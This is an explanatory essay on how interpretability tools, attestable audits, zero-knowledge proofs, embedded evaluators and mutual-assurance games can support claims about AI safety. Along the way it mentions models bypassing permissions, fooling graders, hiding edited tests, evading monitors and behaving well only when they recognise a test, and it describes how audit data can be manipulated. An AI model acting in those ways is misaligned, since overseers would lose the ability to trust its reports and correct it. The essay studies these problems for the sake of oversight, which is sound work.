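Anthropic uses tools of this kind in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. In an August 2026 post on the company's site, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what their result means for such evidence. One recent example is the statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This statement is about the model's beliefs, which CHIVE did not test. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that it is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it seen the bypass as illegitimate. The tools failed to help with claims of this kind, about what would have happened in other circumstances.

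They recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also observe that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the tool contributed.

The CHIVE result may not hold for other kinds of behaviour. Most behaviours in CHIVE are simple mistakes or odd choices, while those in system cards can be more sophisticated, such as writing code to fool a grader, and may have clearer representations. In a comment on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Samuel Marks calls the experiment a fair test and says it lowered his opinion of the tools. But he never expected them to be most useful there, because every question in CHIVE can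 be answered by editing the prompt. He has more hope for cases where such experiments are impractical. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it recognises a test. To check this by experiment, researchers would need a scenario that offers an opportunity for serious harm and still looks real.

This is a reasonable defence of further research on the tools, but it doesn't make their readings more trustworthy in the harder cases, where researchers have no known answers to check them against.

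### How much a second tool adds

Suppose that two tools are informative after all. As with the layered monitors, the second adds less if it shares the first one's errors, and the odds show how much less. Before using them, an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent is deceptive, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each tool is five times as likely to report deception in a deceptive agent as in an honest one. If their errors are independent, two positive reports change the odds to

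$$\frac{1}{9} \times 5 \times 5 = \frac{25}{9},$$

or a probability of about 74 per cent. If the second tool merely repeats the first, the odds are only 5 to 9, or about 36 per cent, so the agent is still more likely to be honest than not.

Most pairs of tools fall somewhere between these extremes. The second factor of 5 should really be

$$\frac{P(B \text{ positive} \mid A \text{ positive, deceptive})}{P(B \text{ positive} \mid A \text{ positive, honest})}.$$

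Suppose each tool flags 50 per cent of deceptive agents and 10 per cent of honest ones, and tool B flags half of the deceptive agents that tool A catches. If B also flags half of the honest agents that A wrongly flags, the likelihood ratio is 1, and B's agreement adds no evidence of deception beyond A's flag. This is easy to miss in practice because the tools disagree about half of the agents A flags, which makes them seem fairly independent.

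### Where shared errors come from

Probes, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders all read activations. If a model's activations at some layer don't contain the reason for its behaviour, no tool that reads only that layer can reveal it. Karvonen and colleagues consider this one possible explanation for their result, since the link between a cause and a behaviour may exist only in the weights or circuits that connect them. In that case, a fourth activation-reading tool would miss the link too, even if it agreed with the other three.

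Some tools are also more closely related than their names suggest. Szablewski and colleagues used both the J-lens and an older method, the logit lens, which applies the model's final token-conversion step to an earlier layer. At the last layer, the J-lens has nothing left to correct, so the two lenses give the same result, and a report that both point to "submarine" there counts as one measurement.

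Tools trained on similar text can learn the same accidental association. If discussions of software tests often mention cheating, a probe for cheating may respond to the topic of tests, and a sparse autoencoder may combine tests and cheating in one feature. Both tools would then indicate cheating when an honest agent was fixing a test.

Many tools also rely on language models to put their results into words. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline in which language models both write and evaluate the labels for a sparse autoencoder's features. A natural-language autoencoder has a similar weakness, because both its halves are copies of the model under study. If both copies associate "xqc" with famous streamers, a description that mentions streamers may help the second copy recover the activation even though Gemma took the name from a default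 setting.

Different tools can also share errors because the same person or model reads their output. In CHIVE, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on between 8 and 16 per cent of claims after using a tool, and all three tools made it more likely to predict that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, more than 80 per cent of the changes went that way, whether or not the edit mattered. As a result, accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones. Perhaps Opus saw no mention of a causal link and took this as evidence that there wasn't one. These figures don't show whether the tools misled it about the same claims. But if an auditor consulted all three and concluded each time that a suspected cause didn't matter, that agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent reports.

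Finally, a property of the target model can affect every tool at once. The models that had learned a habit by imitation were harder to interpret with activation oracles, and Szablewski and colleagues saw similar trends with steering and both lenses. If all four tools find nothing in such a model, its training may be the most likely explanation.

An auditor can reduce these overlaps by combining tools that depend on different things, such as a reading of activations, an experiment that edits the prompt, and an action log that the agent can't alter. The differences between the tools matter more than their number. If she tries ten independent tools, each with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least two will wrongly flag an honest agent. If she reported only those flags, they would look like convergent evidence, which is one reason for an outsider to choose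 the tools in advance.

### When tools answer different questions

Two accurate tools can disagree because they measure different things. The Mechanistic Validity project, which sets standards for claims about circuits, used two methods to look for the circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject. One analysed the structure of the model's weights, and the other used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. The project measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which for two sets of components $A$ and $B$ is

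$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

*Criterion C5*, the standards page on agreement between methods, reports an index of about zero for two methods and offers three interpretations. One of the methods may be flawed. The methods may detect different real properties, since a component can have the expected structure without affecting the output, and vice versa. Or "the subject-verb agreement circuit" may be too vague to refer to one thing. The two methods may also have found different working circuits, since several circuits in a network can perform the same task.

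Researchers have studied this problem for longer in feature attribution, where a "feature" is part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or an applicant's income. These methods assign each part a share of the credit for a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six such methods on four tasks and found that their rankings of the same inputs had a median correlation below 0.5, which they called the disagreement problem.

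Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, including what to compare the input with. Suppose a bank scores applicants by $2 \times \text{income} + \text{savings}$, in suitable units, and one applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 3. Compared with someone who has no income or savings, her income contributes 2 points and her savings contribute 3. Compared with an average applicant who has an income of 0.2 and savings of 2.5, her income contributes 1.6 points and her savings only 0.5. Both calculations are correct, but they rank income and savings in opposite orders.

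Other methods differ in how they define an absent input, or in which slightly altered inputs they test. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable. Agreement can be just as uninformative. For example, KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide credit using a method from game theory. If its estimates match an exact calculation, that confirms they are accurate but is not evidence that Shapley values are the right measure.

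The shop agent's auditor has the same difficulty, because her three tools measure different things. An agent that honestly thought the test was outdated, and had learned in training that graders check tests, might produce all three results. To apply the tools to a single claim, she could state the claim as a prediction, such as "if the agent did not represent the surcharge as still in force, it would write a different closing message", and ask what evidence each tool adds for it.

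### Rules for accepting a claim

The Mechanistic Validity project requires at least two methods from different families of evidence, such as one that analyses weights and one that intervenes on activations. For circuits of up to 20 components, it suggests a Jaccard index of at least 0.5 between the circuits the methods find. Two circuits of ten components each would need to share seven, because sharing six would leave 14 distinct components and an index of 6/14, or 0.43. The limit on size is sensible because two methods that each picked two thirds of a model's components at random would reach about 0.5 by chance.

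A stronger verdict, which the project calls "triangulated", requires methods that don't fail in the same ways. *Verdict Tier 4* counts running one kind of patching twice with different settings only as replication, because a flaw in the assumptions behind patching would affect both runs. The verdict applies most strongly to the components that every method finds, and the project withdraws it if the methods turn out to share a hidden assumption. The project considers induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, the best candidates so far. Researchers have confirmed their role from attention patterns, from weights, from a sudden change during training, and by disabling them, which gives much more varied evidence than applying three tools to one set of activations.

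The rule may be harder to satisfy for most circuits, because two good methods can find different working circuits, and the components those circuits share may not be able to perform the task alone.

Yanan Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses the same word for a different kind of test. Long would accept a proposed circuit only if it passes three checks:

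- Necessity: disabling the circuit weakens the behaviour by at least a set amount.
- Sufficiency: patching in the circuit's activations from an input with a different meaning changes the behaviour in the predicted direction, again by at least a set amount.
- Invariance: both effects persist when the language, script or style changes but the meaning doesn't.

One of Long's proposed experiments concerns how a model chooses gendered or inclusive wording when it translates into French. Patching between an English and a German sentence with the same meaning should leave that choice almost unchanged, as should patching features that only identify the source language. If it doesn't, the supposed circuit for gender is partly responding to the language. The circuit's score is the share of such interventions that turn out as predicted, and it must reach a threshold $\eta$ in the worst environment $e$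 as well as overall:

$$\min_e T(e) \ge \eta.$$

To set $\eta$, Long runs the same tests on placebos, such as randomly chosen circuits, and picks a value that very few of them reach. This is a good safeguard because it shows how often a meaningless circuit would pass. For the shop's agent, an auditor could suppress the "workarounds" feature, insert it into runs where the agent would otherwise fix the function, and repeat both experiments in several programming languages. She could then do the same with randomly chosen features.

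But Long's checks all rely on changing activations, so the Mechanistic Validity project would count them as one family of evidence. They protect against a circuit that works only in English, but less well against artefacts of patching itself, such as activations the model would never produce, though Long does limit how much a patch may distort the activations. The two proposals are complementary because Long's varies the inputs and the Mechanistic Validity project's varies the methods.

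Neither removes the need to measure how tools err together. Most interpretability papers study one technique at a time, which is the easiest way to show that a new one works but doesn't show how techniques perform in combination. Other fields have gained a lot by combining existing methods. In 2017, Hessel and colleagues greatly improved a game-playing algorithm by combining several known refinements. Karvonen and colleagues have released their claims and the measured answers, so researchers could now test whether a predictor does better with two tools than with one. They could also count how often two tools mislead the predictor about the same claims, and use those measurements to replace the assumed ratios in the example above.

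### Learning from disagreement

Researchers can often find out why two tools disagree by intervening. For subject-verb agreement, they could disable each proposed circuit in turn and check whether the model makes more grammatical errors. If only the circuit from attribution patching matters, the analysis of weights has probably picked out components that look suitable but have little effect. If both matter, the model may spread the task over several mechanisms, or the two circuits may handle different sentences. If disabling either one alone makes no difference, backup components may have taken over, and researchers would have to disable both circuits together before rejecting them. *Criterion C5* therefore calls for reporting a near-zero overlap as a main result and rules out resolving it by choosing a preferred method.

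Disagreement between a tool and the transcript deserves particular attention, because a natural-language autoencoder that only repeats an agent's written reasoning adds little, as the CHIVE results suggest. Suppose the shop's agent never mentions being tested, but the autoencoder describes it as suspecting a test. Either the description is false or the transcript is incomplete. The auditor could suppress the representation thought to encode this suspicion and count how often the agent edits the test file, then do the same with a random direction of the same size. If suppressing the representation raises the edit rate from 10 to 40 per cent and suppressing the random direction leaves it at 10, the agent's apparent honesty depended partly on something it never wrote down.

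## Turning a developer's internal evidence into an outsider's assurance

An auditor who suppresses a feature herself and sees the agent edit more test files has good reason to trust the result. An outsider gets only a report of it. Suppose the developer tells the shop's owner that a deception probe flagged just 3 of the agent's last 10,000 closing messages, so she can safely leave the agent unsupervised. The developer is the prover, the party making a claim about its system, and the owner is the verifier, the party it must convince. To accept the claim, she has to believe four things:

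- The developer inspected the same model that it deploys.
- It ran the probe as stated, on the messages it describes.
- The probe is faithful, so its scores track what actually drives the agent's messages.
- The result supports the safety claim.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The developer might probe one model and sell a cheaper one, or leave out the sessions with the highest scores. The probe might respond to the topic of software tests rather than to deception. And an agent that never deceives anyone could still delete the shop's customer records by mistake.

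### Committing to one model

A cryptographic commitment prevents a developer from switching models after an inspection. The developer combines the weights $W$ with a long random number $r$, computes a short string

$$c = \mathrm{Commit}(W; r),$$

and publishes $c$. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe the two properties that make this useful. The commitment is hiding, which means that $c$ reveals nothing about the weights. It is also binding, so the developer can't find different weights that match the same $c$. If the developer later shows $W$ and $r$ to an inspector, she can recompute the string and compare.

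A developer could commit to one model and serve customers another, so each answer, or a random sample of answers, needs evidence that ties it to $c$. The commitment should also cover the system prompt and tools of the shop's agent, because a new prompt or an extra tool can change the agent's behaviour without changing the weights $W$. The developer then has to publish a new commitment after every update.

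### Remote attestation

Secure hardware can provide the missing evidence. A secure enclave is a region of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the people who run the machine. In remote attestation, the processor signs a record of the software it loaded, and someone elsewhere checks the signature. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sets out the checks. Combined with a commitment, an inspection of the shop's agent could go like this:

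1. The developer and the verifier agree on a program that runs the probe. Each computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes.
2. The developer starts the program in an enclave, and the hardware computes the hash of what it loaded.
3. The verifier sends a random number that she has never used before.
4. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
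5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with her own. She also checks that the random number is hers, which stops the developer from reusing an old report.
6. The developer sends the encrypted weights into the enclave. The program checks them against $c$, runs the probe on the agreed messages and signs the scores.

The verifier learns the scores without seeing the weights. If the developer also serves its customers from an enclave, the same steps can show which model answered them.

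She still has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a way into the hardware. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers current enclaves probably good enough for commercial models but not for secrets that a major power would try hard to steal.

Researchers call safety tests run in this way attestable audits. Bicakci extends the idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. By Bicakci's account, an applicant could verify that the agency used the approved model and scoring rules on her unaltered proposal, but not that the score was fair.

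*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial of the procedure that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-2, an old and small model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. A researcher wrote the test using made-up versions of both. Each organisation then reviewed and approved the code, the enclave ran it, and the researcher received the result. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, of which the transfer and computation took little more than a minute.

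Harack writes that this approach could work at scale today. The pilot is weak evidence for that, because Trask and colleagues list problems they had not yet solved, including how to coordinate clusters of enclaves, prevent leaks through timing, and hide a model's architecture from the evaluator.

Google made more progress in August 2026 with a test of a proprietary Gemini Flash Lite model in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). Bucknall, Trager and Osborne had argued that outside evaluation needs privacy on both sides, partly because evaluators have to keep their test questions secret (*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, 2025). The test ran in an enclave on Google's own cloud service, however, so a verifier who distrusted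 Google would want to know how much of the enclave's attestation depended on the company.

Both pilots tested what a model writes. A program that reads activations could run in an enclave in the same way, and the verifier would receive its scores without getting access to the activations.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in the developer's hardware. If $T$ is the tool, $x$ the input and $y$ the result that the developer reports, it proves that

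$$\exists\, W, r:\quad c = \mathrm{Commit}(W; r) \;\text{ and }\; T(W, x) = y.$$

The verifier learns that the committed weights really produce this result, and nothing else about them.

In one common design, the developer rewrites the model and the tool as a long list of additions and multiplications. It runs them, records every intermediate value, encodes the record as polynomials and commits to them. The polynomials satisfy a known equation at every point exactly when every step is correct. Otherwise, the two sides are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree $d$ are equal at no more than $d$ points. The verifier therefore asks for the committed polynomials' values at a random point and checks the equation there. If $d$ is a million and she chooses among $10^{70}$ points, a false record has almost no chance of passing. The developer can't adapt the polynomials to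 her choice because it has already committed to them. It also adds random terms so that the verifier learns nothing about the weights from the values it reveals. In practice, a hash function usually picks the point, which reduces the proof to a single message.

Yadav and colleagues built such a proof for explanations. Their example is a bank that refuses someone a loan and has to tell her why, but has an interest in giving a reason she can't contest. The bank uses LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of her application, records the model's decision on each, fits a weighted sum to those decisions, and gives the weights as the explanation.

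A dishonest bank could choose altered copies that make a biased decision look fair. ExpProof prevents this by having the bank commit to one random number and the applicant send another. The two numbers are added to determine the copies, so neither party controls the choice. To save computation, the bank proves only that the finished weighted sum is close to the best possible one, which is much easier to check than each step of the fitting.

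Generating a 13-kilobyte proof took up to about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. But the models were small, either neural networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six decision trees. Bicakci considers that zero-knowledge proofs still require far too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. Attestation is therefore the practical option for a frontier model.

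### Correct computations that mislead

These techniques prove that the developer carried out a computation, not that an explanation is true. A developer could prove that a probe gave the agent's message a score of 0.02 even if the probe were useless for detecting deception. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a bank from training a biased model to produce innocuous explanations.

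A proof can mislead even about a property as simple as accuracy. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes that certify a hidden model's accuracy, fairness or privacy. If the model's owner sees the audit data before committing to a model, the owner can design training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit and fails elsewhere. One such model was more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit data but less than 30 per cent on fresh data from the same distribution. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the manipulation.

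Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, some because they were designed for public test data. The cryptography was sound, but it certified a model's behaviour only on one fixed dataset. To fix this, auditors should test on data that is independent of the model and its training data. They can do so by drawing fresh data after the owner has committed to the model, and they should avoid reusing data that the owner saw in an earlier audit.

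### Drawing the tools at random

The same precaution makes sense for interpretability tools. Suppose that ten tools can test the claim that nothing in the agent's activations leads it to hide an edited test. The claim is false, but six of the tools would miss the problem. A developer who chooses the tools can report three of those six. If the verifier instead draws three at random after the developer has committed to the weights, the false claim survives all three with probability

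$$\frac{6}{10} \times \frac{5}{9} \times \frac{4}{8} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

If she draws five, the probability falls to 1 in 42. But if all ten tools share a blind spot and the problem lies in it, the probability is 1 however many she draws. That could easily happen if they all read the same activations.

Drawing more tools also raises the chance that a true claim will fail one of the tests, so the verifier should investigate a failure before rejecting the claim.

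Neither party should control the draw. They could add two random numbers, as in ExpProof, or use a public source such as a lottery result. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) suggests using such a source to generate test data, and also shows how a verifier can check a large evaluation without repeating it.

Suppose the developer labels 400 randomly drawn transcripts and reports that the agent hid an edit in 2 per cent of them, when the correct figure is 7 per cent. At least 20 of the labels must be wrong. If the verifier relabels 60 of the transcripts at random, she has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those errors. But people and language models often disagree about what counts as hiding an edit. One version of the method allows for such disagreement, but its guarantee holds only if the gap between an acceptable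 claim and one the verifier must reject is more than twice the average disagreement. If two honest graders differ on 3 per cent of transcripts, the gap must exceed 6 percentage points, so the method offers no guarantee for the 5-point gap in this example.

A random draw is also much less useful if the developer has trained the model on the output of all ten tools, since the model may have learned to evade them. The commitment doesn't help, because the training happened first.

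The verifier can ask which tools the developer used in training and exclude them, but she needs a way to check the answer. She could keep a few tools secret, as Google's evaluators did with their prompts, or compare the final model with copies saved before that training. Yadav and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs of training as a defence against models trained to give innocuous explanations. Such a proof could show what objective the developer used, but that may not be enough, because the attack Luck and colleagues describe leaves the training procedure unchanged and manipulates only the data.

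### How much access a verifier needs

No one can prove that a tool is faithful, so the verifier has to test it, and her access limits which tests she can run.

| Access | What the verifier can do herself | What she still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Vary the prompt and count how the behaviour changes | Which model is answering, unless it is attested |
| Recorded activations | Train her own probe and compare its scores with the developer's | That the activations come from the stated model and runs |
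| Weights | Patch features, repeat the experiment with random directions, run new tools | How the developer trained the model and how it uses it |
| A place inside the company | Inspect training data, earlier versions and monitors, and question staff | That the company has not withheld something important |

Access to outputs is more useful than its place in the table suggests, because varying the prompt gives better evidence of what causes a behaviour than an unverified reading of the activations. The verifier can't intervene on recorded activations, so she can't tell whether the direction her probe reads affects the agent. To test this, she needs the weights or a developer who will run her experiments in an enclave.

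Even an outsider with access to the weights may be unable to tell whether a result supports a safety claim, because that can depend on facts outside the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of whether a company's monitors cover everything it runs. Apollo, which evaluates models for hidden misbehaviour, also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

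A reviewer can sometimes tell from a developer's report alone that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and development, and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and because of the coarseness and framing of the questions. Reviewers can find this kind of weakness without access to the model's activations, but they have to be free to publish it.

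### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

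Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic may redact certain kinds of information. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. SecureBio, a biosafety group in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

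Independence is harder to ensure. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company, but its first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and also runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

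METR published its first findings under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The report opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

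Deeper access gave METR more evidence, but readers could check less for themselves. They have to rely on METR's judgment, and assess its competence and independence without seeing most of the evidence that persuaded it. This is still better than trusting the developer, especially because METR disclosed how much it had to leave out.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo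 researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will give them records of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards. These records might let Apollo tell whether training rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor, which an outsider with only the finished weights could not easily establish.

The other projects are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, whose project is the only one of the four centred on interpretability, will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and he thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives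 outsiders little new reason to believe that they are.

Critics argue that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI in any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

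Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may redact evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. These rights matter because readers can give a report less weight if they know its limits.

It is also unclear whether employees will speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

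### Certification and insurance

Private certifiers, insurers and large customers could also act as verifiers. Some researchers propose interpretability as the technical basis for these verifiers' decisions. They argue that behavioural tests show only compliance, while causal evidence about a model's internals could show whether the model is aligned. They therefore want developers to design models to be auditable from the start, instead of explaining them afterwards.

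Insurers are promising verifiers because they lose money if they accept a false claim about a model. They also need only enough evidence to tell which customers are likely to suffer losses, not a complete explanation of the model. Attested tests could give insurers that evidence without requiring developers to reveal their weights.

Insurers would find it hard to connect an interpretability result to losses. Suppose that 2 per cent of firms using AI agents make a claim each year, and that an insurer hopes the rate is only 1 per cent among firms whose agents pass a set of interpretability tests. The insurer would need a year of data on about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need more if many firms used the same model, because one flaw could cause losses at all of them at once. Developers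 would probably have replaced the models by the time the insurer had the data.

A discount for passing would also give developers a financial reason to train on the tests, which could break the link the insurer had measured between passing and safety. For now, an insurer has better reason to base its prices on tamper-proof logs, limits on what an agent can do, and past incidents. It could still pay for interpretability research after a loss, when investigators know which behaviour to explain and can rerun the model to test their answer.

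## Assurance that runs both ways, between rivals and between AI agents

An insurer that doubts a developer's evidence can refuse to cover the developer's customers without having to prove anything about itself. Two rival developers, or two states that fear each other's AI systems, each want evidence from the other and must also supply their own. Mutual assurance means that both sides have good reason, based on evidence they can check, to believe each other's claims.

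Assurance is harder when each side is both prover and verifier. A rival that learns how a model works could copy its design or look for weaknesses to attack, whereas an insurer can do little with the knowledge. Neither side will want to rely on a tool that the other built, because the builder may know how to fool it. A side that opens its systems to inspection also needs to know that the other is equally exposed and is not showing inspectors a harmless model in place of the one it uses.

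### A game with imperfect readings

Suppose two rival developers each promise to stop any training run in which a model learns to evade its monitors. Stopping is expensive, so each would prefer to carry on while the other stops. One side's payoffs might be:

| | The other keeps its promise | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise (cooperate) | 3 | 0 |
| Break it (defect) | 5 | 1 |

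This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores higher by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, so both break it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping it.

Now let each side read the other's systems before it decides, and suppose that only two policies are possible. A reciprocator cooperates if its reading says that the other side is a reciprocator, and otherwise defects. A defector always defects. Each reading is right with probability $q$, and the two sides' errors are independent. When two reciprocators meet, each can expect

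$$3q^2 + 5q(1-q) + 0 \cdot q(1-q) + (1-q)^2 = 1 + 3q - q^2.$$

If a reciprocator reads the other party correctly with probability $q$, a defector who meets one gets 5 when the reading is wrong and 1 when it is right, for an average of $5 - 4q$. Reciprocating with a reciprocator gives a higher average when $q$ is above $(7-\sqrt{33})/2$, or about 0.63.

| Chance that a reading is right | Reciprocating earns | Always defecting earns | Two reciprocators both cooperate |
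|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.00 | 25% |
| 63% | 2.49 | 2.48 | 40% |
| 75% | 2.69 | 2.00 | 56% |
| 90% | 2.89 | 1.40 | 81% |

Even a poor tool could meet the threshold of 63 per cent accuracy, but just above it, two willing parties both cooperate in only 40 per cent of encounters. Mutual defection also remains stable. Against a party certain to defect, a reciprocator earns only $q$, because it gets nothing whenever it misreads the other side, while another defector earns 1. Accurate readings make cooperation worthwhile once both sides expect it, but they don't create that expectation.

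The two kinds of error have different effects. If readings recognise reciprocators at a rate $s$ and catch defectors at a rate $d$, reciprocating pays when

$$1 + 3s - s^2 > 5 - 4d.$$

With $s$ at 90 per cent, $d$ must be at least 53 per cent. Even a tool that never flagged an honest party would have to detect more than half of the dishonest ones.

The arrangement can fail when one side reads the other more accurately. Suppose developer A reads B correctly 90 per cent of the time, while B reads A correctly only 55 per cent of the time. A would earn about 1.8 by reciprocating and 2.8 by defecting, so A defects, and B's best reply is to defect too. A side's honesty depends mainly on how well the other side can read it. A would therefore gain by giving B the better tool, since each would then earn 2.89 by reciprocating instead of 1 by defecting. However, B could also use the tool to practise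 evading A's readings. A smaller drawback of sharing one tool is that its errors might coincide. If they always affected both readings together, reciprocators would earn $1 + 2q$, and the threshold would rise to 0.67.

### What rivals could develop together

If neither side accepts the other's tools, they might build some jointly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four areas of research for four dangers: cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or let the rival do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

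Bucknall and colleagues judged two areas less difficult than the others. One is verification mechanisms, which are methods of confirming claims about AI systems and the resources behind them. For example, a method for confirming how much computation a training run used probably won't improve anyone's model. The other is shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents, which mostly record what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model. Joint evaluations are also riskier because they may involve techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations, and note that some parts of each carry little risk.

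Interpretability is not among the four. It fits only partly into verification, which they define as confirming a claim rather than uncovering something new. For example, verification includes checking that a developer trained a model on a stated dataset, but not finding out what data the developer used. By that standard, a probe for one agreed property comes close to verification, but a sparse autoencoder does not, because it lists features that nobody asked about. Rivals could avoid exposing their own systems by developing interpretability methods on models with public weights, but they would still risk helping each other build better models.

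The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues use as a precedent, addressed a similar distrust of the other side's instruments. Its members may fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. The equivalent for interpretability would be a probe that both sides had examined and that reported only an agreed score. A party could still hide a flaw in a jointly built probe and use that flaw to feign compliance. To reduce this risk in verification tools generally, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws.

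### Checks on chips before checks on models

A certified probe would be of little use if a state could run it on one model and keep another in an undeclared data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore concentrates on hardware. Chips are physical objects, so states can control them more easily than data or algorithms. States can't yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but the report estimates that they could after a few years of serious effort. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

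In the proposed scheme, each state acts as the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. Hardware in these data centres produces cryptographic commitments to the data their computations use, including code and model weights. The two states also build and guard a neutral data centre whose contents neither can read. The prover sends its data there. The centre checks the data against the commitments, runs the verifier's secret tests, and releases only the results. The commitments could come from security features in existing AI chips or from new devices attached to the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to design and deploy such devices within months, whereas new chip features would take years to spread.

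Interpretability could supply some of the tests. For deployed models, the report allows for automated tests of a model's inputs, outputs or "detailed internal operations", and a probe would test the last of these. Hardware checks can establish that a state declared a training run and followed the agreed plan, but not whether the resulting model hides misconduct from its monitors. An interpretability test would try to find that out, though it would depend on the hardware checks to show that it was run on the right model.

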